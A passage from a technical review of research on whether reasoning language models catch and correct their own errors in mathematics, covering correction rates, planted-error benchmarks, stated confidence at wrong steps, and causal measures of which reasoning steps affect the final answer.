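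*AhaPro* (2026) also gives both rates, for newer models, but on Chinese picture puzzles instead of mathematics. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong first answers, after the researchers excluded one correction that only swapped two closely related forms of a phrase. The correction rate can therefore differ several-fold between recent models on the same kind of task.

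Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about continuing. In *FoE*, they argue that a model's first solution is usually the best, compared with the alternatives that follow it. Their figures for five models on AIME 2025 imply correction rates of about 5 to 8 percent, in line with Kang's for that benchmark. They also state that later solutions mislead a model that was right at first up to 18.8 percent of the time. But their percentages leave out cases where both the first and later solutions were right, so 18.8 percent is not the share of right first solutions that the model later gets wrong.

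The results still conflict. Jiang and colleagues found more losses than corrections for every model, including Qwen3-8B, but in Kang's study that model's accuracy rose after the first answer. This may be because a model can write a bad alternative solution and still give the right final answer. Kang's comparison of first and final answers is more useful to a reader who will act on the final answer.

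Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured more directly how often a model loses a right answer. They asked a small distilled version of R1 for its answer every 512 tokens, without affecting the original trace. On 379 MATH500 problems, the model had a right answer by 2,048 tokens. The researchers then sampled four new continuations from the first point in each of these traces where the answer was right. Only 3.6 percent of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. Most of those came from a few problems, and 348 of the 379 problems had none.

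Their study also explains why long traces can look harmful when they aren't. On the harder problems, accuracy among the model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Traces on the easier of these problems finished first and dropped out of the average, which on its own would have lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. The traces that were still running improved by 8.5 points, though some of that gain must have come from finishing the solution rather than checking it.

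### What the double-checks contain

These counts don't show what a model does between one answer and the next. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 277,534 steps, mostly paragraphs from DeepSeek-R1's mathematical traces, into 17 categories. The categories separate checking earlier work from finding the cause of an error, considering what would have happened otherwise, and changing strategy. People labelled 9,841 of the steps and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest. Gemini's agreement with the human labels was good overall (a kappa of 0.81) but weaker when every category counted equally (0.59), because it struggled with rare categories such as finding the cause of an error.

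Weakly justified guesses came later in failed traces, on average 47 percent of the way through, compared with 35 percent in successful ones. Recalled analogies also came later in failed traces. In one failed trace, the model accepted a formula for counting Sudoku-like grids, citing "references I found", and then settled on a wrong answer. Late guesses may be more a symptom of failure than a cause, since a model may resort to guessing when it has run out of better ideas.

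Double-checking after giving an answer did little to improve it. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks repeated the earlier reasoning, which is unlikely to reveal a mistake in it.

This is better evidence of superficial checking than Kang's percentages, because a shortage of wrong answers can't explain a correction rate of zero. But the sample is small. Chen and colleagues describe 62 wrong answers, and although the two models made no genuine corrections, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. The formatting fixes also raise the possibility that some of Kang's corrections only changed formatting.

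The pattern may not hold for newer models. When Chen's team repeated the analysis on MiniMax-M2, guesses no longer came later in failed traces, and more self-checking was correlated with right answers, unlike in the earlier models. MiniMax-M2 still seldom looked for the cause of an error. The correlation suggests better checking but doesn't prove it, and the analysis doesn't show how many wrong answers MiniMax-M2 corrected.

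### Training and prompting models to check better

If checks are often weak, training on examples with more checking might strengthen them. Kang's team tested this with traces in which R1 or Qwen3-8B reached the right answer and then repeated it many times. They cut each trace after its first answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth, and had the model that wrote the trace produce a final response from each cut. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because traces with more checks are longer, the last set covered about half as many problems as the first.

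The team trained a Llama and a Qwen model on each set. With Qwen3-8B's traces, training on six answers per trace instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and the text after the first answer for only 0.3. With R1's traces, first answers added 2.65 points and later text added 1.15. The models trained on Qwen3-8B's traces took about as many tokens as before to reach an answer, which suggests they hadn't just learned to check more before committing to one. Kang's team suggests that rechecking exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, had a similar effect on two other models. Better first answers raised their accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while later checks added 0.1 and 0.3.

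Examples of successful correction did not help either. The researchers varied the share of training traces that contained a correction from 0 to 100 percent. Whatever the share, a wrong answer had only a 4 to 6 percent chance of being followed by a right one. (At 5 percent per check, three checks would correct about 14 percent of errors if each were an independent attempt. They probably aren't, since a model that has missed an error once is likely to miss it again.)

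Imitating traces may be a poor way to teach checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained explicitly to judge whether their own solutions are right became better at finding and fixing errors mid-reasoning than models trained only to produce solutions.

Prompting can also help models correct their errors. Chen's team took the 62 failures, cut each trace after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model with instructions and examples to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model corrected 43 of the 62, or 69 percent.

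So the models often had the ability to find the right answer and didn't use it, much like Schoenfeld's students. But all 62 answers were wrong, and a prompt to look for the cause of an error reveals that. A user who doesn't know whether an answer is wrong would have to give the same prompt for right answers too, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those the model would abandon. It also doesn't compare the prompt with simply trying again from the same point, which would have corrected some of the wrong answers by chance.

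d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, avoid the first of these problems by asking for reconsideration whether the first attempt was right or wrong. They studied smaller Qwen and Llama models during reinforcement learning. The models changed strategy of their own accord in only about 6 percent of traces, and these changes seldom improved accuracy. But a prompt to reconsider, used when the model's word choices showed high uncertainty, raised accuracy on MATH500 by 8.41 points. Part of that gain may still come from having a second attempt. Both studies suggest that when a model reconsiders matters a good deal, and that models are not very good at choosing the moment for themselves.

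### Checks before the first answer

A model may already have caught several slips before it states what Kang treats as its first answer, and a count that starts there misses those checks. Most checks in the ReasoningFlow traces concerned intermediate steps. Lee and colleagues found that 20 percent of the corrected steps went on to support a right final answer, compared with 5 percent of the original steps. About 80 percent of all wrong steps never fed into a final answer, often because the model had dropped that line of work.

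In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted how often models find an error when they recheck an intermediate result. They used GPT-5 to separate these rechecks from changes of strategy and to judge the outcome of each recheck. Between 85 and 95 percent of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. The share that corrected it could still be several times higher than the share Kang found after the first answer, although the two studies define a check differently. These figures don't show what share of wrong intermediate results the models corrected, because nobody counted the ones that the models never rechecked or failed to catch.

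The team also tested what the rechecks contribute. Whenever one of three models began a recheck, a program inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Traces became 11 to 13 percent shorter, and average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, this means that rechecks had led to correct answers on about 7 percent of the problems it would otherwise have got wrong. The true figure may be higher, since the models sometimes rechecked anyway.

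Long and colleagues then tried to remove only the unnecessary rechecks. They built a collection of 10,000 past rechecks, each labelled necessary or unnecessary, and blocked a new one only if more than 80 percent of the 30 most similar cases had been unnecessary. Traces were still 8 to 9 percent shorter, while accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third. These changes are too small to show that blocking rechecks improves accuracy, but the method lost less accuracy than blocking every recheck did. About 30 percent of the rechecks in the collection were labelled necessary, at least twice the share that the headline figure implies. Either the collection is not typical of ordinary traces or the labels depend heavily on how the researchers asked for them.

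A model's word probabilities may also help identify useless checks. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that the word "wait" tended to have a lower probability when it opened a check that merely affirmed earlier work. Blocking the word in those cases shortened the output of five models by 8 to 19 percent with little or no loss of accuracy.

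### Planning to check again

Much of the planning in a trace also concerns checks. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) studied newer models that reach a first answer early, at a median of 8 percent of the trace for Qwen3.6, 11 percent for Qwen3 and 21 percent for Gemma-4. Between 82 and 88 percent of the models' planning sentences came after the first answer. Each new round of checking typically opened with a short plan such as "Let me check again." This is another reason not to take a high planning count as a sign of careful preparation.

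These models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Wang and colleagues identified the experts that the router chose more often during planning sentences and blocked it from choosing them. This shortened Qwen3's output by 22 percent on 100 MATH500 problems. Blocking the experts associated with reflection instead made the output 5 percent longer, apparently because the model still planned and carried out new rounds of checking.

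To find out where the saving came from, the researchers cut each of Qwen3.6's traces on 100 MATH500 problems at the first answer and blocked the planning experts on only one side of the cut. Blocking them before the answer changed almost nothing, as the model took 422 tokens to reach an answer instead of 441. Blocking them after the answer saved as much as blocking them throughout, and accuracy rose from 84 to 97 percent. Such a large rise on fairly easy problems may mean that many of the original traces ran out of tokens while still checking. If so, the rise is weak evidence on whether the checks themselves introduced errors.

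With its planning experts blocked, the model still made plans, but it planned to wrap up more often. The team generated the next passage with and without the block at 314 points after the first answer. Blocking the experts raised the number of plans to wrap up from 23 to 68 and lowered the number that started a new approach from 23 to 11. Across four models and four benchmarks, not all of them mathematical, the best version of the method for each cut the output by a median of 30 percent, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point.

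This intervention reduced accuracy surprisingly little, given that stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer reduced it by 3.8 points. The intervention is gentler, since the model can still check its answer before finishing, and the models are newer. The evidence for the planning explanation is weaker than the evidence for the savings. GPT-5.5 assigned all the labels, and the paper reports no comparison with human labellers. The paper also acknowledges that planning and reflection are hard to separate when a sentence both expresses doubt and proposes a check.

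## Planting errors to test whether models notice them

A model may leave a wrong answer in place because it didn't notice the error, or because it noticed but couldn't fix it. The correction rates in the previous section don't separate these two causes. A model that notices 20 percent of its errors and fixes half of those corrects 10 percent overall, as does a model that notices 50 percent and fixes a fifth of those. Telling the first model when its answer is wrong would help it a lot, while the second mostly needs to get better at mathematics.

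Researchers can test whether a model notices errors separately from whether it can fix them by planting a wrong step in a solution. They let the model continue and see whether it recovers. Because they know where the mistake is, they can also point it out and see whether the model can then fix it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures detection, localisation and correction separately, and reports that Claude detected 10 percent of errors while GPT-3.5 detected 82 percent. A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, though, since a model that called every answer wrong would detect every error.

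### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presents models with the same error in two places. In one version, the error is in the user's message. In the other, Tsui puts it at the start of the model's own response, as if the model had written it, and lets the model continue. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own response, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

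The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers (such as 1 + 1 = 3), 1,313 grade-school word problems in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with wrong solutions that language models had really produced. A model corrects an error if it ends up with the right answer. Tsui then calculates a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own text ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

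For 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. On the word problems, these models got an average of 88 percent right when the error was in the user's message and 18 percent when it was in their own text.

Some of this gap may have little to do with noticing errors. A model has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop once its own response contains a complete answer, as it does in Tsui's example after "The answer is 3." Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who seems to have written the error from the effect of whose turn it appears in. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, which fits this explanation, since the word gives the model a reason to keep writing. But "Wait" also hints that something is wrong, like the prompt that Chen's team gave after wrong answers, and the benchmark includes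 no right answers to test whether the hint makes models change those too.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The median example answer used to train ordinary chat models contains no words like "wait" or "hmm", while the median reasoning trace in the OpenThoughts3 collection contains 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Its accuracy on word problems rose from 2 to 36 percent when the error was in its own text, but fell from 65 to 56 percent when the error was in the user's message, which also lowers the measured blind spot. More than 98 percent of the traces weren't about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of reconsidering and little new mathematics.

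The next table shows how often some of the other models reached the right answer, as percentages. The first figure in each pair is for errors in the model's own text and the second is for errors in the user's message.

| Model | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 / 79.7 | 1.9 / 65.2 | 2.0 / 18.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 46.2 / 90.6 | 59.9 / 69.2 | 48.9 / 49.1 |
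| R1-Distill-Llama-70B (reasoning) | 85.0 / 95.8 | 91.6 / 88.9 | 65.6 / 62.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69.2 / 82.2 | 32.8 / 88.4 | 8.0 / 38.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7 / 99.7 | 65.5 / 97.4 | 57.6 / 87.7 |

Reasoning training removes most of the gap, and the larger distilled model did slightly better with errors in its own text on two of the three sets. The two Claude models have average blind spots of 52.5 percent (Haiku) and 41.4 percent (Sonnet). Sonnet 4's largest gap is on the trivial questions, where a lack of knowledge can't explain it. Both Claude models are now old. Tsui could not test most other closed models because their developers don't let users write the beginning of a response.

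### Confidence at the first wrong step

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026), the experimenter plants doubt rather than errors, which the models make on their own. The study covers four models without reasoning training: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters. The models made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and the middle difficulty levels of MATH500. After each step, the model had to state, as percentages, its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was right.

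Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15 to 85 percent of its attempts, so that a failure would not just mean the problem was too hard. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step in each attempt, given the correct solution but not the confidence figures, and found errors in 2,017 attempts. On 100 flawed solutions that people had already annotated, it identified the first wrong step in 85, and it correctly judged 97 of 100 sound solutions to be free of errors.

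The models' stated confidence hardly changed when they made errors. At the first wrong step it averaged between 95.1 and 99.9 percent, depending on the model and which of the two percentages is used. Confidence that the solution was on track fell by 10 points or more at 8.7 percent of Llama's errors and at under 2 percent of the other models' errors. Even Llama's drops were poor evidence of a mistake, because they also occurred at 4.1 percent of comparable correct steps.

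On-track confidence separated sound steps from those at or after the first error with AUROCs of 0.500 to 0.561, where 0.5 is chance. These figures compare steps at the same position in a solution. Without that restriction, guessing that later steps are more likely to be wrong scores 0.69 to 0.74, better than any model's stated confidence.

Phi-4 wrote a figure close to 100 percent after nearly every step, so its figures could not have distinguished correct steps from incorrect ones. A model might still register an error without expressing it as a percentage, and researchers can look for signs of this in its internal activations. Theron did not examine the activations or test whether the models would have spotted the error if asked to review the solution separately.

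### Planting doubt

To test the effect of a warning, Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step and changed both confidence figures to either 95 or 10 percent. The model then continued from there eight times. Using 10 percent instead of 95 gave the model no information about what went wrong, but it raised the share of continuations that reached the right answer from 21.2 to 27.5 percent for Qwen, 10.6 to 20.8 for Llama, 4.7 to 8.4 for Mistral and 2.0 to 24.5 for Phi-4.

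In a second version, the prompt also instructed the model to re-examine its work whenever its confidence that it was on track fell below 50 percent. The gain from planted doubt grew to 15.0 points for Qwen, 15.9 for Llama and 35.0 for Phi-4, but shrank to 2.5 for Mistral.

Theron concludes that the models' main weakness is detecting errors, since they respond when someone else raises doubt. That seems partly right. When the experimenter added a sentence saying the step contained an error, the models corrected 13 to 43 percent of the solutions, compared with 3 to 21 percent when left alone. But even when the models were told where the error was, most solutions stayed wrong, including on problems that the same model had solved in other attempts. Better detection would help these models considerably, but they would still often fail to correct the errors they found.

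Doubt also did harm when the step was correct. Theron repeated the test on correct solutions cut off at similar points, and the 10 percent figure lowered the share that ended correctly for all four models. The largest drop was 22.8 percentage points, for Llama with the instruction to re-examine. The models seem to treat doubt more as a reason to change a step than as a reason to check it.

### How precise a warning must be

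These gains and losses determine how accurate an error detector has to be before its warnings are worth giving. Let π be the detector's precision, the share of its warnings that fall on steps that really are wrong. If doubt at a wrong step adds G points and doubt at a right step costs L points, the average effect of a warning is

πG − (1 − π)L

This is positive when π is greater than L ÷ (G + L). For Llama with the standard prompt, G is 10.2 and L is 13.0, so the break-even precision is 13.0 ÷ 23.2, or 56 percent. The table gives the results for each model, with thresholds that Theron calculated from unrounded figures.

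| Model | Prompt | Gain at a wrong step (points) | Loss at a right step (points) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Re-examine | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Re-examine | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Standard | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Re-examine | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |
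| Phi-4 | Standard | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 | Re-examine | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |

The thresholds are rough, especially for Phi-4, which had only 25 flawed solutions and 18 sound ones. They are also somewhat too low for Llama, because the gains compare a planted confidence of 10 percent with a planted 95 percent. With its original confidence figures, Llama corrected 13.4 percent of the solutions, and lowering them to 10 percent added only 7.4 points. If the loss at right steps stayed the same, Llama's break-even precision would be about 64 percent.

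These levels of precision are harder to reach than they seem because most steps are right. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 steps, 100 of which are wrong, and flags 80 percent of the wrong steps and 10 percent of the right ones. It would give 80 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, a precision of 47 percent. With the standard prompt, a detector this precise would help Qwen and barely help Phi-4, but would make Llama and Mistral worse.

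Llama's own drops in confidence would be a far worse detector. At the rates above, they would flag about 9 of the 100 wrong steps and 37 of the 900 right ones, for a precision of 19 percent. False alarms can ruin correct work, and they accumulate over a solution. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a solution whose first error is in its sixth step has a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm before that step.

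All four models date from 2024 and none was trained to write long reasoning traces, so their results are weak evidence of how today's reasoning models respond to their own errors. Tsui's results suggest that reasoning training changes the behaviour Theron measured. Theron's experiment still shows that a model can respond to doubt without being able to raise it at the right moment. The break-even calculation applies to any model, but the gains and losses must be measured again for each one.

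### Recovery from inserted thoughts

Two studies planted errors in the traces of reasoning models and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* that the models recovered poorly. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that models recovered nearly perfectly in most cases.

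Yang and colleagues began the reasoning traces of five distilled R1 models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with one of four kinds of unhelpful text: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, or an attempt at the right question that reached a wrong answer. When asked directly, most of the models could tell that the first three kinds were unhelpful. They were much worse at recognising wrong solutions, and did so less accurately than they solved the same problems from scratch.

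But models that could identify unhelpful thoughts didn't necessarily recover from them. Accuracy fell for every kind of inserted text, by as much as 92 percent of its original level. Larger models did worse than smaller ones after a short passage about an unrelated question, even though they were better at identifying such passages. The researchers read 30 failures of the largest model in this condition. In 29 of them, the model reconsidered its work at least once, but only to check details of the irrelevant problem. Schoenfeld would probably have recognised this pattern of checking the work without checking whether it addressed the right problem.

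Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution, or after a full-length solution to an altered question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A general instruction to find and correct mistakes barely improved accuracy.

Von Recum and colleagues used gentler interventions. They took correct traces from nine open reasoning models, cut each trace at one of five points, changed it there, and had the same model continue eight times. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. For mathematics, they used 600 competition problems that all the models had solved. Most models still got the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. Recovery was also generally high on logic and similar problems, and the strongest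 models kept over 99 percent accuracy after five wrong steps in a row.

The difference in design explains much of the disagreement. In the first study, a model is given a whole line of reasoning it didn't write, sometimes with a final answer. In the second, it sees one bad step among its own correct work, on a problem it can already solve. A model that recovers also hasn't necessarily noticed the error, since it can ignore the planted step and continue from the correct work before it. And some of the planted steps may not have been wrong. In the paper's example of a wrong step, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 500 plus the number, and this result is 12 less than nine times the number. Both statements follow from the problem.

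Expressions of doubt became more common just after most of the changes, then returned within about five sentences to their normal level, about 15 percent of sentences. When another model paraphrased the beginning of a trace, it removed much of the hedging, and the share of sentences expressing doubt stayed below 8 percent after the reasoning model took over. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. Von Recum and colleagues take this as evidence that doubt helps models recover. It may well, but the paraphrased traces were also much shorter for most models, and successful traces elsewhere contained only slightly more doubt than failed ones.

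The continuing model's overall ability mattered more than which model had written the earlier text. QwQ-32B recovered on 97 percent of problems when it continued traces from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. The smaller model recovered on only 67 percent when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, barely more than the 65 percent with its own.

### Training models to catch their own errors

Training a model to solve problems does not reliably teach it to judge its solutions. *FABSVer* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models rewarded for right answers tended to accept their own wrong answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* tests whether the reverse works better, with models learning to solve problems by being trained to judge solutions. The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, only to say whether their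 own solutions were right. Each training batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

To test the result, the researchers had each model judge solutions written by a distilled R1 model. Training to judge raised the smallest model's accuracy from 45.6 to 62.3 percent, while training to solve problems raised it only to 46.0 percent. The largest model scored about the same either way, with 69.5 percent after training to judge and 68.8 percent after training to solve. These are fairly modest verifiers, and the advantage of training to judge might disappear in larger models.

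Training to judge improved solving about as much as training to solve did. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4 percent across six sets of mathematics problems after training to judge, and 38.9 percent after training to solve. It used only about a quarter as many tokens after training to judge as after training to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the highest average, 40.3 percent.

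As mentioned earlier, one test found that training a model to judge helps it fix errors mid-reasoning. In that test, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems. The result supports the researchers' explanation that the model had become better at spotting errors as it worked, although the model could also have become better at restarting from a poor position.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026) extended this training in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* by teaching a verifier to imitate a better-informed version of itself. Accuracy on hard mathematics roughly doubled when a model used the verifier's feedback to revise its solutions. This is encouraging evidence that poor self-checking is partly a result of training and not a fixed limit.

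### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A planted error can be easier to fix than one the model would make itself. A model usually makes a mistake because it assigns the wrong step a high probability, whereas an experimenter may insert a mistake that the model would never have written. Tsui tested this with errors that models had made and left uncorrected. Even when these errors appeared in the user's message, the models that had made them fixed only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. When planted errors appeared in the user's message, the 14 models fixed an average of from 62 percent on the harder problems to 91 percent on the trivial ones.

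So the 64.5 percent blind spot is a poor estimate of how many ordinary mistakes a model could fix if it noticed them. The comparison is somewhat skewed because it excludes mistakes that the models corrected as they went. But the difference is large, which suggests that many natural errors in small models reflect a lack of knowledge.

Training on planted errors has the same problem. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to correct inserted mistakes learned to do so reliably, but did not become reliable at correcting their own. This was true even on very simple tasks, and although the inserted mistakes covered the same general range as the models' own.

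Newer models may also recognise that someone else wrote the planted text. Wang and Mahajan (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, added statements to models' responses that contradicted the models' usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these insertions as foreign, with no false alarms. Models often returned to their usual position without mentioning the insertion. The study didn't use mathematics, but a model that recovers from a planted wrong step might also be reacting to an unfamiliar style.

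The best check on these results is to measure how often current models detect their own errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) does this for ten agents that carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The agents checked their work over 99 percent of the time and detected 61 percent of their wrong solutions on average, with a range of 49 to 72 percent. When a check reported an error, it was right 93 percent of the time. Accuracy rose by 25 points on average between the first complete solution and the last. These agents can run programs to test their work, so their detection rates may be higher than those of a model that checks a mathematical argument only by writing more text.

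## Altering or resampling steps to see which ones affect the answer

Planted errors show whether a model can recover from a mistake, but not whether the checks in an ordinary trace affected its answer. To test this, researchers take a trace that the model wrote unaided and alter a step, delete it, or restart the model from just before and just after it. If the answer barely changes, the step had little causal importance. A check can still have been worth doing even if it left a particular answer unchanged.

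### Necessity and sufficiency

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, give each sentence of a trace a True-Thinking Score. They cut the trace off right after the sentence, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. Then they repeat this with each number in the sentence shifted by up to 3, or with the sentence deleted if it contains no numbers. The difference between the two probabilities is the sentence's necessity, or how much the model needs it when all the earlier steps are intact.

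To measure sufficiency, they also alter the numbers in all the earlier steps and again compare the original sentence with the altered one. This tests whether the sentence can lead the model to the answer when the text before it no longer does. The score is the average of the two differences, ignoring their signs:

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Here is an invented case, using the sentence "5 × 3 × 3 = 45" from the divisor problem. The figures are the probabilities of the answer 45.

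| Earlier steps | Sentence as written | Sentence altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 (necessity) |
| Altered | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 (sufficiency) |

The score is (0.01 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.155. The sentence would look almost useless if we measured only necessity, because the model can work out 45 from the exponents it has already written.

Many steps score close to zero on both. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 percent of those from Kimi-K2.6. Nearly 30 percent scored that low even for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score of the eight larger models. High scores are rare. Only 6.4 percent of a 7-billion-parameter distilled model's steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3.

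Zhao and colleagues call the low-scoring steps "decorative", which is a stronger claim than their measurement supports. The model has to answer immediately after each step, so the score misses any effect the step has on later reasoning. For example, a model that has to answer right after factorising 3,600 might give 45 a probability of 0.02 whether the factors are right or wrong, because it hasn't counted the divisors yet. The factorisation would score near zero even though the rest of the solution depends on it. They acknowledge that the method can miss some causal pathways. They also report that later steps score higher on average, as one would expect if the method underrates early steps.

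Ye, Loffgren and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They corrupted individual steps in syntactic, logical and arithmetic tasks and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. Steps beyond 70 to 85 percent of the way through the trace had little effect or a negative one. Models verify most often towards the end of a trace, so this result would apply to many checks.

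The low-scoring steps are indeed ones that the model can manage without. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and asked for an answer, accuracy on MATH largely held up, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But this shows only that the model can do without those steps after it has written the full trace. The remaining half may contain results that the model could reach only by writing the removed steps.

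They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 traces pruned in this way. Its responses to MATH problems shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 88 percent. (The paper describes this as a 66 percent reduction, but these figures give 33 percent.)

### Self-checks that a model ignores

Some low-scoring steps are checks. In one trace, a model calculates the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14 inches, then writes "Wait" and recalculates it with more decimal places. Every step of the recalculation scored below 0.005. In another, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then repeats the algebra. Altering the second pass changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact.

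A check that confirms a right answer should change very little. A model whose results are mostly right has few errors to fix, even if it checks well, so a measure of how necessary its checks are would be close to zero in most traces.

Sufficiency is more informative about checks, because altering the earlier steps introduces errors for a check to catch. In the clearest example, the altered steps point to a wrong answer, the check that follows is correct, and the model gives the wrong answer anyway. In a matching example, the model follows its check and reaches the right answer. So models sometimes ignore a correct check, but a low score doesn't prove that one did. The probability of the right answer may be near 0 with or without the check, in which case the model ignored it, or near 1 both times, in which case the model didn't need it. The second explanation seems likely for the trigonometric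 problem, which is routine.

The test is also rather hard on the model because it makes the model answer at once. When a check contradicts a page of earlier work, the model can't stop to find out which is wrong, as a careful solver would. Oddly, the necessity half also gives a check a low score if someone plants a wrong number in it and the model still answers correctly. Von Recum and colleagues counted much the same behaviour as successful recovery.

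Zhao and colleagues then used a technique called steering to try to make models use the checks they had ignored. They took the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the model's activations while it processed the check. At best, this corrected about 51 percent of the answers that had gone wrong despite a correct check. Some of these corrections may be accidental. In a related test, meant to make models disregard an altered step, steering in random directions corrected between 21 and 77 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the problems.

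### Resampling from each step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid altering the text at all. At every step of a trace, they restart the model 50 times and count how many of these rollouts end with the same answer as the original trace. The change in that proportion across a step is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(same final answer, continuing from after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it)

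A second version of the measure replaces "same final answer" with "correct answer".

The main example is a long solution to a competition geometry problem that contains two similar self-checks. In the first, the model writes that it may have made "an error in the problem setup" and that it will look again. In the second, 85 steps later, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first check didn't change the probability of the final answer, which was correct. The second exposed a sign error and raised that probability from about 52 to about 94 percent. The second check is more specific, but specificity isn't a reliable sign that a check matters, because models also write many specific doubts that have no effect.

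With 50 rollouts on each side, a single comparison can miss a change of more than 20 percentage points. The researchers therefore look for stretches of the trace where the probability stays level and pool the rollouts within each stretch. They call a step consequential if the level shifts at exactly that step and the shift is at least 95 percent likely to exceed 10 points. When they picked steps using half the rollouts and retested them on the other half, 97 to 99 percent passed again. The method works less well when confidence builds gradually, because no single step is responsible.

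Consequential steps were rare. For Qwen3-1.7B, they made up about 2 percent of steps with reasoning off and about 0.5 percent with reasoning on. The median reasoning trace for AIME problems had around 300 steps, so 0.5 percent is one or two steps per trace. Harder problems had more consequential steps.

In correct solutions written with reasoning off, steps that expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work were more likely to be consequential than any other kind. With reasoning on, steps that expressed doubt or changed course were the most likely to be consequential on both AIME sets, while on the easier GSM8K problems calculation steps were. Most steps that expressed doubt, checked work or changed course still made no measurable difference, but some correct solutions depended on the model reconsidering.

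Advantage has a blind spot for reliable checking. Suppose a model has just made a slip, and that in 98 percent of rollouts its next step is a check that always puts the slip right. In the other 2 percent it carries on without checking and reaches the right answer half the time. Before the check, the probability of the right answer is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. After the check it is 1, so the advantage is only 0.01, even though skipping the check would have cost 50 points. Du and colleagues derive the general relationship:

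effect compared with not taking the step = advantage ÷ (1 − probability of taking the step)

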